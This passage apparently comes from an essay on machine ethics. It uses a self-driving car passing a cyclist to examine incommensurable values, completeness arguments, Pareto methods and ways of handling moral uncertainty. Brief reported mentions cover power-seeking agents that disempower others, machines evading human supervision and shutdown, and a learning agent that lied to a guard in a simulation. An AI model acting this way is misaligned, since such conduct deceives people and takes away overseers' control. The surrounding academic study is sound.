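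People who disagree about the weights can sometimes still agree on what the car should do. A person who gives equality half the weight of the average risk and another who gives it three times the weight will both choose the wide pass. But someone who thinks the cyclist has a right not to face a risk of 4 for other people's benefit won't accept any weight that lets a large enough benefit to others outweigh that right. Geisslinger and colleagues partly accommodate this view by keeping the cap outside the weighted sum, but they still have to decide how high to set it and what the car should do when every path exceeds it.

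## Values that cannot be put on one scale

A planner that adds up weighted scores can compare any two paths, because either one total is lower or the totals are equal. Completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, similarly requires every rational agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. So far, the designer's problem has been to find the right numbers. If completeness fails for some choices, there are no right numbers for them, but a car that maximises expected utility will still act as if its numbers were right.

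### The small-improvement test

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, tests the axiom with a story from the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. A student must choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to care for his elderly mother. He thinks neither option is better. To check whether he thinks they are equally good, suppose he learns that he could contribute slightly more to the fighting than he had thought. If the options had been equally good, this would make joining the better one. If he is just as torn as before, they were not equally good.

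The test relies on transitivity. If A and B are equally good and A+ is better than A, then A+ must be better than B. A driver might be torn in the same way between waiting 108 seconds behind the cyclist and squeezing past. If she thought the two equally good, she would prefer waiting 107 seconds to squeezing past. If she is still torn at 107, the options are incommensurable, meaning neither is better and they are not equally good.

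Incommensurability is a relation between options, and options that involve different values are not always incommensurable. Safety and punctuality are different kinds of value, but arriving a little late is clearly better than taking a 50% chance of killing a pedestrian. Value pluralism therefore makes incommensurable options likely, but some choices are still easy.

Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, show that the test is one of three arguments of the same type, and derive the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incomplete preferences. They add that the result need not threaten rational choice, and arguably does so only if the preferences are complete after all. For example, if the driver's preferences were complete, we would have to describe her as indifferent between squeezing past and each wait, although she prefers the shorter wait.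 This would violate transitivity, which is more serious than having no preference.

### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Some philosophers think that one of the student's options is better, or that they are exactly equal, and that he just can't tell. Similarly, someone who lifts two heavy suitcases may be unable to tell which weighs more, even after a gram is added to one, though both have definite weights. Wang reports that this is a minority view and observes that the student would probably stay torn even if he could predict exactly what each choice would achieve. This does not refute the view, because he might know all the consequences and still not know how much they matter.

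Others, including John Broome, think that "better" is vague, as "tall" is. Some people are clearly tall and some clearly are not, but there is no exact height at which tallness begins. Ruth Chang thinks that the student's options stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. Options on a par are similar in value, but there is no precise rate for trading off the values they serve. According to Wang, Chang holds that it is always wrong in some way to pick arbitrarily between options on a par. Wang disagrees, and thinks one may toss a coin to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona.

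A car's designer has different work to do under each of these readings. If people are merely ignorant, there is a correct weight to give an injury, and she can assign probabilities to the candidates. If "better" is vague, some weights are clearly too low and others clearly too high, with no sharp boundary between them. If waiting and squeezing past are on a par, no amount of research will uncover an exact weight.

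### Swapping one's way to something worse

The main argument for completeness is that an agent with incomplete preferences can end up worse off through its own choices. Suppose a car is waiting behind the cyclist and ranks neither waiting nor a close pass above the other. It pulls out to begin the pass, then drops back because it does not rank finishing the pass above waiting either. It is now back where it started but has lost ten seconds, even though no step went against its preferences.

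Philosophers use arguments of this kind to show that rationality requires complete preferences. Some AI safety researchers go further and predict that sufficiently advanced machines will have complete preferences. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley distinguishes the two claims and objects that neither is a theorem. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem follows from its axioms, but an argument that agents must obey those axioms needs substantive assumptions. Thornley thinks one of the crucial assumptions is "likely false".

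He replies that the agent can adopt a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. When the car pulled out, it turned down the original wait. Dropping back would mean a longer wait, which is worse, so the car finishes the pass. The rule never makes the car act against a preference, because the car did not prefer dropping back to finishing.

Defenders of completeness have a longer series of offers that is meant to trap even an agent that looks ahead. Suppose an agent holds A, which it prefers to A−, and it prefers A− to A−−. It also prefers B to B−, but it is torn between anything in the A family and anything in the B family. It receives three offers, and if it accepts one the series ends:

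1. Exchange A for A−.
2. Exchange A for A−−.
3. Exchange A for B.

If it refuses all three, it chooses between keeping A and taking B−. Suppose it reasons backwards from that final choice, where it might take either. At the third offer, refusing B could leave it with B−, which is worse, and could not lead to anything it prefers to B, so it would accept. At the second offer, it would have no preference between A−− and B, and might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with A−−, which is worse than A−, and could not lead to anything it prefers to A−. So it accepts A−, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

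This reasoning assumes that the options an agent refused earlier do not affect its later choices. An agent that follows Thornley's rule knows it will never take A−− after refusing A−, or B− after refusing B, so it can safely refuse everything and keep A. Defenders answer that a refused option is gone, and that an agent that lets it affect the next choice is like a gambler who cares about money he has already lost.

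The answer is somewhat convincing for a person who considers each offer without regard to earlier ones. It is less convincing for a car, because the designer writes the software for the whole manoeuvre in advance and can easily make the car remember what it turned down ten seconds ago. Critics also say that an agent with the rule has in effect completed its preferences, since after choosing B over A it acts as though it preferred B to A−. Supporters reply that the rule changes only the agent's conduct, because it might still take either B or A− if it had made no earlier choice.

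The dispute remains open, and it depends partly on how one interprets the hard cases. Johan Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* considers someone torn between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer, and distinguishes incomplete preferences from merely indeterminate ones. He argues that the difference is crucial to the corresponding argument for transitivity. An engineer who wants to rely on completeness therefore has an argument for it, but competent philosophers reject some of its premises.

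### What a weighted sum misses

Engineers face the same problem when they build machines with several objectives. A self-driving car's planner needs a single number, so it usually combines its objectives into one weighted score. Wang notes that no one claims the weights express a defensible ethical judgement.

The alternative is to keep the objectives apart. An option is Pareto optimal if no other available option does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. All three are Pareto optimal. If the first objective has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are

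10 × w, 10 × (1 − w), and 4

At least one of the first two sums is always 5 or more, so an engineer who uses a weighted sum rules out (4, 4) whatever weights she sets. If the scores are the well-being of two people, (4, 4) is the only option that leaves both with something, and many people would choose it. The engineer could select it with another formula, such as one that maximises the lower score.

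Which options are Pareto-optimal also depends on what counts as an objective. If the designer of the car behind the cyclist counts total injuries and delay, the wide pass is not Pareto-optimal, because the close pass takes no longer and injures fewer people. If she counts each person's risk separately, the wide pass becomes Pareto-optimal, because it is safer for the cyclist than the close pass and faster than waiting.

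Wang illustrates the method's proper use with a study of liver transplants by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues. Offering livers over longer distances makes access fairer between regions, but increases transport time and the risk to the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies and recorded the deaths, differences between regions, transport distances and distribution of livers by severity of illness under each. They identified the policies that did worse than another policy on every measure, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

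Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that keeping a list of Pareto-optimal options only defers the conflict between values. When a machine such as a car acts, it has to take one option from the list. It will either use weights implicitly, break the tie arbitrarily or refer the matter to a person. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri holds that there are no correct weights to discover. Even if correct weights exist, the problem remains whenever a machine has to act and nobody has agreed on them.

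### Whether a machine can recognise a hard choice

Wang argues that today's AI agents cannot even recognise incommensurable options. The argument has five steps:

1. Options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal.
2. An AI agent with several objectives chooses by optimising, either with a single combined score or with a list of Pareto-optimal options.
3. A combined score makes any two options either ranked or equal, so it leaves no room for incommensurability.
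4. A Pareto list leaves room for it but cannot pick it out, because the list may also contain options that are equally good and options of which one is clearly better.
5. So neither method lets the agent identify incommensurable options.

Wang supports the step about Pareto lists by imagining a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If a machine counts cake as a separate objective, both options are Pareto optimal because each does better on one objective, even though no sane person would find the choice hard.

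The step about optimising is more open to dispute. A chatbot can discuss Sartre's student at length and describe his choice as hard, but Wang replies that the model is predicting text, not weighing the war against the mother. Wang also denies that we could detect a hard choice by checking whether a machine gives each option a probability of about 50 per cent, because it might do the same when it is uncertain or when the options are equally good. But these points concern current methods. The argument does not rule out building a different kind of agent, and Wang accepts that the problem may be solvable.

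Whether values can be put on one scale matters most when people agree that there is no exact answer. Wang imagines ethics experts who are certain, and unanimous, that no precise weighting of efficiency and fairness is correct. A machine with precise weights would conflict with their view, and neither disagreement nor uncertainty among them would explain the conflict. Utilitarians would see no problem, since they think well-being settles every comparison. Nor would strict followers of Rawls, who rank principles in a fixed order. A designer who adopts the completeness axiom therefore sides with theories like these against most forms of pluralism, which supports the shared-problems argument's premise about taking sides.

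Wang also claims that an agent that recognised a hard choice still could not resolve it. For Wang, people resolve a hard choice by deliberating until they prefer one option, without learning new facts. If the student decides to fight, he has changed what he cares about most, and so partly remade himself. A machine would have to revise its own objectives in a similar way. Some programs do modify their rewards, but only under higher-level rules that people wrote for their own purposes.

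This conclusion depends heavily on the definition. Parents, laws and employers also change people's priorities, and it is not obvious how independent a change must be before it counts as resolving anything. A car may not need the ability anyway, because it only has to make an acceptable choice, and its designer or a regulator can do the deliberating. Wang also doubts whether we should want machines that revise their own objectives, since they might adopt dangerous ones and would be harder to understand.

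The machine must then handle a hard choice by either asking a person or picking arbitrarily. Chang recommends that it stop and wait for human input. Wang points out that a car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be dangerous and defeat its own purpose. Arbitrary picking is quick and may be fair, but it weakens the link between an agent's reasons and its acts, which matters for holding the agent accountable.

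### Two arguments against a single utility function

The cases so far depend on how torn somebody feels. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, has an argument that starts from mathematics. Population ethics studies how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy a short list of attractive conditions. The simplest one Eckersley reports uses four conditions, and invented numbers show how they collide. Start with a million people, each with a welfare of 100:

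- Raise them all to 101 and add a vast crowd whose lives are barely worth living, at 1. Everyone who already existed gains and the new lives are good, so the result is no worse.
- Put everybody at 2 instead. If the crowd is large enough, this equal population is at least as good, because most people gain and the inequality disappears.
- Raise everybody from 2 to 3, which is plainly better.
- Compare the result with the original million. It seems that a million splendid lives are at least as good as any number of lives at 3.

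Together these judgements make the original population better than itself. Anyone who wants a complete ranking must give up at least one of them.

Eckersley suggests giving up completeness, so that the ranking can leave some comparisons open. He proves that it must leave at least two open, because accepting three of the judgements above would form a chain that settled the fourth comparison the wrong way. Alternatively, he suggests keeping complete rankings but spreading probabilities over them. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four judgements, so the probabilities of breaking each one must add up to at least 1. At least one judgement therefore has a 25 per cent or greater chance of being broken. In a theorem with n steps, this minimum is 1/n.

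The argument does not apply directly to the car behind the cyclist, because the car's choice affects three people who already exist. Eckersley thinks that trolley problems for cars have had too much attention, and is more concerned with systems that allocate medical care or control weapons. He conjectures that similar results hold wherever welfare, freedom, knowledge and fairness conflict. A designer could keep the utility function by accepting one of the unattractive conclusions, as some philosophers do. Eckersley objects on political as well as philosophical grounds, since people do not agree on which conclusion to accept and he thinks it would be irresponsible to build one of them into a machine. The theorems thus show that a complete utility function requires accepting at least one such conclusion, as does any ethical theory that ranks all populations.

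When such an agent cannot decide between options, it could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random, search for a clearly better act, treat the options as equal or do research to break the tie. Eckersley calls none of these ideal. He also conjectures that a powerful agent with a fixed, open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, while one with uncertain objectives usually will not, which he sees as a further benefit of uncertainty.

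In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) also connect incompleteness with safety. They study a machine of the kind Russell proposes, which can act on what it has learned about a person's preferences or defer to her. In their model, the machine always defers to a fully rational person. When the person is not fully rational, it stays under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what she wants.

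The trouble arises because developers commonly collect preferences by showing a person two answers from a language model and making her choose one, without letting her say that she cannot compare them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who must choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the machine, because she may choose differently each time. The driver who is torn between waiting and squeezing past might wait on Monday and squeeze past on Tuesday. A machine that assumes complete preferences could wrongly infer that she is careless, or that she finds the two options equally good and would always wait if the wait were a second shorter.

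Benavoli and colleagues also want a machine to treat an instruction to shut down as more important than any amount of other work, because if obeying had only a finite value, a sufficiently valuable task could outweigh it. But this requires a lexical ranking, which has the same difficulty with small risks as a ranking that puts human life first. The machine would put a slight increase in the chance of receiving and obeying a shutdown instruction ahead of all its useful work.

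### Acting on what every valuation agrees on

A designer who cannot defend one price for a serious injury may still be able to defend a range. She can repeat the calculation for every price in the range, and have the car reject any act that is worse than some other act at all of them. Suppose she thinks that reasonable prices run from $0.5 million to $3 million:

| Price of a serious injury | Wait | Close pass | Wide pass |
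|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $0.475 | $0.20 | $0.25 |
| $1.6 million | $0.64 | $0.64 | $0.80 |
| $3 million | $0.85 | $1.20 | $1.50 |

The wide pass costs more than the close pass at every price put on an injury, so the car can reject it without anyone settling that price. Whether waiting or the close pass costs less depends on whether that price is above or below $1.6 million, so both remain options.

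Wang proposes a similar mechanism to let machines recognise hard choices. The machine would contain several reward models with slightly different weights and would prefer an option only if all of them ranked it higher. Wang adapts the idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a torn person to a jury whose members rank the options in different but permissible ways. The mechanism passes the small-improvement test, because the models still rank the options differently if the wait in the cyclist example drops from 108 seconds to 100. With time valued at $13.30 an hour, all the models rank waiting higher only if the wait falls below about 34 seconds, and all rank the close pass higher only if it rises above about 203.

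This is probably the best a defender of the neutrality claim can do with conflicting values. The car avoids acts that nobody in the range would defend, and its designer learns which choices remain contested. But the result depends on whose views she includes, and the more views she treats as reasonable, the less they agree on. In the table, everyone's risks count equally. If she adds a valuation that prices an injury at $1 million but counts the cyclist's risk one and a half times, the wide pass costs $0.55, waiting $0.575 and the close pass $0.60. The wide pass is now best on one valuation, so the car can no longer reject it.

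Better data on the risks would not settle the choice between waiting and the close pass, since the table already treats the risks as known. The designer could narrow the range of prices, but the old official fractions for grade 3 and grade 4 injuries still give prices on either side of $1.6 million. She could instead minimise her largest possible regret. If the right price is $0.5 million, waiting costs $0.275 more than the close pass. If it is $3 million, the close pass costs $0.35 more than waiting. The close pass has the larger possible regret, so under this rule the car should wait. But if she measures regret in injuries rather than dollars, by dividing each figure by the price of an injury, the regret is equivalent to 5.5 injuries per ten million manoeuvres for waiting and about 1.2 for the close pass, so the car should make the close pass. The rule gives an answer only after she has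 chosen a unit, and she has no neutral reason to choose either.

If neither act is better, she might let the car pick at random. That may be harmless once, but it goes wrong over many encounters. Suppose the car meets two cyclists and the risks are the same each time, but waiting would take one minute behind the first and three minutes behind the second. In both cases, passing is better on some valuations in the range and waiting is better on others. If the car happens to squeeze past the first cyclist and wait behind the second, it loses three minutes. Waiting behind the first and passing the second would have carried the same total risk and lost only one minute, so it is better on every valuation in the range.

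To rule out such patterns, the car must wait whenever the delay is below some cut-off and pass closely whenever it is above. A cut-off of 108 seconds implies a price of $1.6 million per injury, and each other cut-off implies a different price. Whoever writes the rule for a fleet therefore has to adopt one price within the range, even if she believes no price in it is more correct than the others.

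## Uncertainty about which ethical theory is right

A designer who has to assign a single value to an injury may believe that a correct answer exists but that she doesn't know it. Perhaps utilitarianism is right and she should add up everyone's losses, or perhaps the cyclist has a right that outweighs the passenger's time. She already uses decision theory to handle uncertainty about facts, so she could treat ethical theories as hypotheses too.

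### Giving each theory a probability

On this proposal, the designer gives each theory a probability, which philosophers call her credence in it, and scores every act under every theory. The expected moral value of an act is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the probability of the theory:

EMV(a) = Σ P(T) × v(a, T)

The expected choice-worthiness of an act a is the sum, over ethical theories T, of P(T) × v(a, T), where P(T) is the probability that T is correct and v(a, T) is how good a is if T is correct. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), MacAskill and Ord observe that many people treat maximising this sum as the default view but few have argued for it. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend it at book length. In 2017, Bogosian discussed moral uncertainty for machines, and Bhargava and Kim recommended the expected-value approach for self-driving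 cars.

Suppose the designer gives a probability of 0.6 to theory U, which is roughly utilitarian, and 0.4 to theory K, which gives the cyclist's claims more weight. The close pass scores 10 under U and 0 under K. Waiting scores 8 under U and 5 under K.

Close pass: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Wait: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8

The designer thinks U is more likely to be correct, and the close pass is better under U. The car still waits, because the close pass is a large mistake if K is correct and waiting is only a small mistake if U is correct.

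MacAskill and colleagues support this kind of hedging with the example of a doctor who has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. Giving the woman all of it would bring her welfare to 50, and giving the chimpanzee all of it would bring its welfare to 100. If they share it, each will have 49. The doctor thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare matters as much as a person's and that it doesn't matter at all. Sharing therefore has an expected value of 73.5, while giving everything to either patient has an expected value of 50. The doctor knows that sharing isn't the best act on either view, but it is the only option that isn't gravely wrong on either view.

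MacAskill and colleagues also argue that moral uncertainty should be treated like other kinds. A person who is unsure whether to eat chicken may not know whether her doubt concerns what chickens can experience or which experiences matter morally. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decision rules, she might have to find out which kind she had before she could decide. Moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise, but the same is true of the thousandth digit of π, and someone who hasn't worked it out can still sensibly pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7. If the analogy holds, any doubts about maximising expected utility also apply to moral uncertainty, and MacAskill and colleagues accept that a cautious rule like Buchak's should apply to both kinds of uncertainty or to neither.

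The philosophers Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman reject attempts to account for moral uncertainty in deciding what a person ought to do. They argue that this depends on which moral theory is correct, not on her doubts about it. Weatherson adds that a good person cares about things like other people's suffering, not about rightness as such. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a conscientious person can care about both, and that she still needs some way to act on the beliefs she has. An engineer who doesn't know which theory is correct can't program a car to follow the correct one.

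The probabilities are harder to defend. In the example, the car waits if the designer gives U a probability below 5/7, or about 71 per cent. A colleague who gave it 75 per cent would build a car that squeezes past. Engineers can check a forecast about swerving cyclists against what cyclists do, but nobody has a record of how often ethical theories turned out to be true. MacAskill and colleagues argue that most people should be less sure of their moral views than they are, partly because people who claim to be 98 per cent certain of something are wrong about 30 per cent of the time. They don't try to settle how probable each theory is.

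### Looking for a common scale

If we halve K's scores, waiting scores 2.5 under K and the close pass still scores 0. The expected moral value of waiting falls to 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 5.8, while the close pass stays at 6, so the car makes the close pass. Yet K hasn't changed, because the unit of its utilities is arbitrary, as is the unit of U's. Adding their scores is like adding dollars to yen without an exchange rate, because neither theory specifies how its units convert into the other's.

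*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) uses a simulated trolley problem to show how much the scale of a theory's penalties matters. An agent can divert the trolley, which harms one person, or do nothing, which harms everyone on the main track. The utilitarian theory subtracts a point for each person harmed, while the deontological theory subtracts a point only if the agent diverts the trolley. With five people on the main track, the agent should divert the trolley if utilitarianism has a probability above 20 per cent. If the deontological penalty is instead set at 10 points, which would be equally legitimate, utilitarianism needs a probability above about 71 per cent. Ecoffet and Lehman think there is no fact about which penalty is correct.

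The doctor's case avoids the problem because both of her views measure human welfare in the same way, but U and K may have no such quantity in common. MacAskill and colleagues think that comparisons across theories are still often meaningful, and they estimate one for Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. They put the cost of saving a child's life through charity at about $3,200. Most people think it would be wrong to let a child drown to save that much money, and would probably still think so if the rescue had only a one-in-ten chance of success. At one in a hundred they are less sure. This suggests that refusing to give if Singer is right is at least ten times as serious as giving needlessly if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times as serious. Someone who thought Singer had a 10 per cent chance of being right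 should then give, while someone who put the chance below 1 per cent could keep the money.

The designer could use a similar method to compare U with K. But the exchange rate would then depend on her own moral intuitions, and a colleague with different intuitions would get a different rate.

A more mechanical approach is to normalise the theories by rescaling their scores so that each has the same spread. One version gives each theory's best available act a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. With only two acts, the close pass scores 1 under U and 0 under K, and waiting scores the reverse, so the close pass wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The result would be the same even if the close pass were as wrong as attempted murder under K. When two theories disagree about two acts, this method always chooses the act that ranks higher under the more probable theory, regardless of how much is at stake.

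To account for differences in stakes between situations, the designer can measure each theory's spread over many situations. Suppose that across all the driving the car will do, the typical gap between two acts is 2 points under U and 2 under K. Behind the cyclist, the gap is 2 under U and 5 under K, so U counts for 0.6 × 2/2 = 0.6 in favour of passing and K for 0.4 × 5/2 = 1 in favour of waiting. The car therefore waits. In a city full of cyclists, the typical gap under K might be 4 points. K would then count for only 0.4 × 5/4 = 0.5, less than U's 0.6, and the car would pass the same cyclist at the same risk. The designer has to decide which roads to average over, and neither theory specifies which.

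Some theories give no amounts. A strict Kantian may only sort acts into permitted and forbidden, and other theories may only rank them. MacAskill has proposed handling rankings with the Borda count, a voting method in which an act gets one point for every act ranked below it. Suppose U ranks the close pass first, the wide pass second and waiting last, and K ranks them in the opposite order. Weighted by probability, the close pass gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, the wide pass gets 1 and waiting gets 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. But if the designer lists waiting at three different distances as three separate acts, the best of them gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8 points and the close pass gets 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the car waits. She could count the three as one act, but she would have to judge how similar acts must be to count as one.

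### Theories with enormous stakes

Even with an agreed scale, an improbable theory can determine the decision. With K's scores at half their original size, the close pass leads by 6 to 5.8. On theory Z, endangering someone for convenience is monstrous, so the close pass scores −1,000 and waiting scores 0. If the designer gives Z a 1 per cent probability, and U and K share the other 99 per cent in the same proportions as before, the close pass falls to about −4.1 and waiting to about 5.7. The car then waits because of a theory that its designer is 99 per cent sure is false. To let it pass, she would have to put Z's probability below about 1 in 5,000, and few people can say whether their confidence in an ethical theory is above or below that. The problem is worse with an absolute prohibition. If she represents it as an infinite loss, any probability above zero is enough to rule out the prohibited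 act, and two opposing prohibitions leave her with no defined answer.

One defence is that small chances of very bad results ought to count. People buy fire insurance even though their houses will almost certainly not burn down. MacAskill and colleagues make a related point about theories that demand great sacrifices. If a theory seems implausible because it is so demanding, that is a reason to give it a low probability, but someone who also rejects the method for giving it weight has counted the same objection twice. This defence is reasonable when the stakes are limited. It is less helpful against Z, because anyone can invent a theory whose stakes grow faster than its probability shrinks.

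Normalising is the more practical remedy, because it stops a theory from having more influence just because its numbers are large. But it would also reduce the influence of a theory for which a great deal really was at stake. Someone in 1780 who gave a small probability to the view that slavery was a moral catastrophe should arguably have given that view a lot of weight.

### Following one theory, voting and bargaining

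If the designer follows only the most probable theory, she needs no common scale and Z has no influence, but the result depends on how she counts theories. If she divides U into two versions, one that measures well-being by pleasure and another that measures it by satisfied desires, and gives each a probability of 0.3, K becomes the most probable theory at 0.4. The car now waits, although both versions of U favour passing and nobody has changed their mind about anything relevant.

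The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman answer that two theories count as one if a person is certain she will never face a case in which they conflict. MacAskill and colleagues reply that theories divided so finely will each have a tiny probability. They imagine someone who assigns a probability of 2 per cent to utilitarianism and 1 per cent to each of 98 slightly different theories that favour the worse-off. If she follows the most probable theory, she acts in a way she is 98 per cent sure is wrong.

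She could instead choose the act that is most likely to be right, however many theories recommend it. This rule doesn't depend on how she divides the theories, but it ignores how seriously wrong the act might be. Under this rule, the car makes the close pass whatever scale she uses, because that act has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The doctor, under the same rule, should not share the medicine.

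Nick Bostrom proposed a moral parliament in 2009. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. If K's delegates care a lot about cyclists and little about speed on empty motorways, they can give way on motorways in return for more room for cyclists. Bargaining can also do without a common scale. In a formula based on the work of the mathematician John Nash, the parliament chooses the act with the largest value of

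(gain under U)^0.6 × (gain under K)^0.4

where each gain is measured from what would happen if the talks failed. Halving K's scores multiplies every act's result by the same factor, so the choice stays the same.

Suppose the car can also pass slowly, leaving a little more room, and that this scores 9 under U and 4 under K on the original scale. If failed talks leave each theory with its worst result, 8 for U and 0 for K, only the slow pass is better under both theories, so the parliament chooses it. But if failed talks lead to a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of U's favourite act and a 40 per cent chance of K's, the expected score under U is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, and U's delegates will reject a slow pass worth 9. The designer no longer needs an exchange rate, but she has to decide what happens when the delegates disagree, and that decision can affect the car's choice just as much.

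These methods give different answers, and people who study them disagree about which is best. A designer who is unsure could give each method a probability too, but she would then need a method for combining methods, and she might be unsure about that. MacAskill and colleagues deny that this regress must go on forever. They argue that a person could be uncertain at any particular level without being uncertain at every level at once, and that people lose track of what the question means after three or four levels. They suggest that the designer go up only until she reaches a level at which she has no doubts, and follow the answer there. They also point out that everyone has to rely on some principle that applies even to people who doubt it, and that this is true even of those who say each person should handle moral uncertainty however they like.

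This is a good answer to the charge that the project is incoherent, but it gives less support to the neutrality claim. The designer has to stop at some method, and she doesn't hedge that choice. With the original scores, the car waits if her method is to maximize expected moral value and squeezes past if it is to follow the most probable theory.

### Ecoffet and Lehman's voting agents

In a 2021 machine-learning conference paper, Ecoffet and Lehman were among the first to build such methods into agents that learn. Their agents moved around a small grid containing a trolley, a switch and between one and ten people on the main track. Ecoffet and Lehman compared two methods of voting among ethical theories.

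In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory and tries to get the best results for it. Every program has the same budget of votes, which it can cast for or against any action, and the system multiplies its votes by the theory's probability. In the simple trolley problem, the more probable theory always won, whether one person or ten stood on the track, because both programs learned to cast all their votes. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and the stakes of the second were unknown, the programs sometimes saved votes in case the second was more serious.

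In another test, Nash voting also practically never chose the compromise. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Pushing was best under the utilitarian theory and worst under the deontological one, doing nothing was the reverse, and diverting the trolley was the compromise, tolerable under both.

The other method, variance voting, divides each theory's scores by their typical spread across the situations the agent meets, then weights them by the theory's probability. It does not let programs vote tactically. Its choices depended on the number of people at risk, and it chose the compromise when the two theories had similar probabilities.

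Normalising the theories' scores had a different weakness, which was that adding an option neither theory would ever choose could change the agent's decision. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that would harm 300 people, the agent switched in many cases from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The added action widened the range of utilitarian scores far more than the range of deontological ones, so after normalising, the utilitarian difference between one victim and ten shrank almost to nothing. If the agent only ever faced the case with ten people on the track, the probability of utilitarianism needed for it to divert the trolley would rise from 50 to about 77 per cent. A self-driving car always has terrible options, such as driving onto a crowded pavement, and its designer would have to decide which of them to include in the calculation.

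Ecoffet and Lehman connect these failures to a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow. Unless one theory always decides the outcome, no voting method without randomness can both respect every unanimous preference and ignore options that nobody would choose. An agent could instead pick a theory at random, with each theory's chance equal to its probability. But if it drew a new theory at every step, and a theory with a 0.1 per cent probability favoured shutting down the internet forever, the agent would eventually do so.

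Ecoffet and Lehman also found a problem that arises only when choices come in sequence. In one test, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. With a standard learning method, it often lied and then didn't push, which was bad under the deontological theory and useless under the utilitarian one. The method had scored lying under utilitarianism as if that theory would also control the next step, but it lost that vote. They fixed this by making each theory's scores reflect what the agent would actually do next.

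They trained each version only once, in a very simple world, and present the results as illustrations. They don't recommend one method over the other. The probabilities come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of people with a stake in the system, and the designer can change them later without retraining the agent.

### Kolker and colleagues' test of regret

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, handle uncertainty about ethical theories without assigning the theories probabilities. They adapt a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which an agent imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. Under a given theory, an outcome counts against an act if another act could have turned out better and the agent could have known in advance that the other act had better prospects.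 For example, someone who turns down an apple for a coin toss that might win a holiday in Hawaii has no reason to think she chose badly if she loses. The machine picks the act that is most likely to lead to an outcome that doesn't count against it.

Kolker and colleagues use the test case of a university library system that could recommend a book to a student the night before an exam. The system can tell that the book is useful only from other students' borrowing records. A recommendation raises the student's chance of passing from 30 to 54 per cent. When only passing counts, the system recommends the book. When the researchers add a rule against misusing data, recommending the book always breaks the rule and so always gives grounds for regret. Not recommending it gives grounds for regret only if the student fails, which is 70 per cent likely, so the system makes no recommendation. Kolker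 and colleagues warn that combining incompatible theories in this way may produce the worst of both worlds.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to sequences of actions. Its "Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process" replaces the single reward of an ordinary Markov decision process with several theories, each with its own way of judging what happens. Each theory has a rank, which it may share with others. The planner discards every policy that isn't Pareto optimal, then chooses the remaining policy with the lowest "non-acceptability", the probability of ending with grounds for regret, counted separately for each theory. Grounds for regret under a lower-ranked theory don't count if a higher-ranked theory favours the policy.

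The test case is an old puzzle about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. Without insulin, Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying every ten minutes, while Carla would have a 10 per cent chance if he took hers. When Hal's welfare and Carla's have equal rank, the planner has Hal steal the insulin, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. When Carla's welfare ranks higher, he must stay at home because no risk to her is allowed. Adding an absolute rule against stealing, at equal rank, raises non-acceptability to 0.237, but Hal still steals. If the rule permits stealing with compensation, he leaves as much money as he can and non-acceptability is 0.147. This is not strictly comparable with 0.237, because Carla's welfare also ranked below Hal's in that run.

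The method needs no common scale because it counts how likely regret is and ignores how serious it would be. In the cyclist example, a designer might give equal rank to a utilitarian theory that prices injuries and delay as in the original table and a theory that condemns injuring the cyclist. Waiting almost always loses forty cents that a close pass would have saved, so its non-acceptability is close to 1. The close pass gives grounds for regret only if the cyclist is hurt, which has a probability of 4 in ten million. The car therefore passes closely, and it would do so even if the delay cost only one cent more than the added risk. If the designer instead words the duty as a ban on exposing the cyclist to avoidable danger, every close pass breaches it and loses its advantage.

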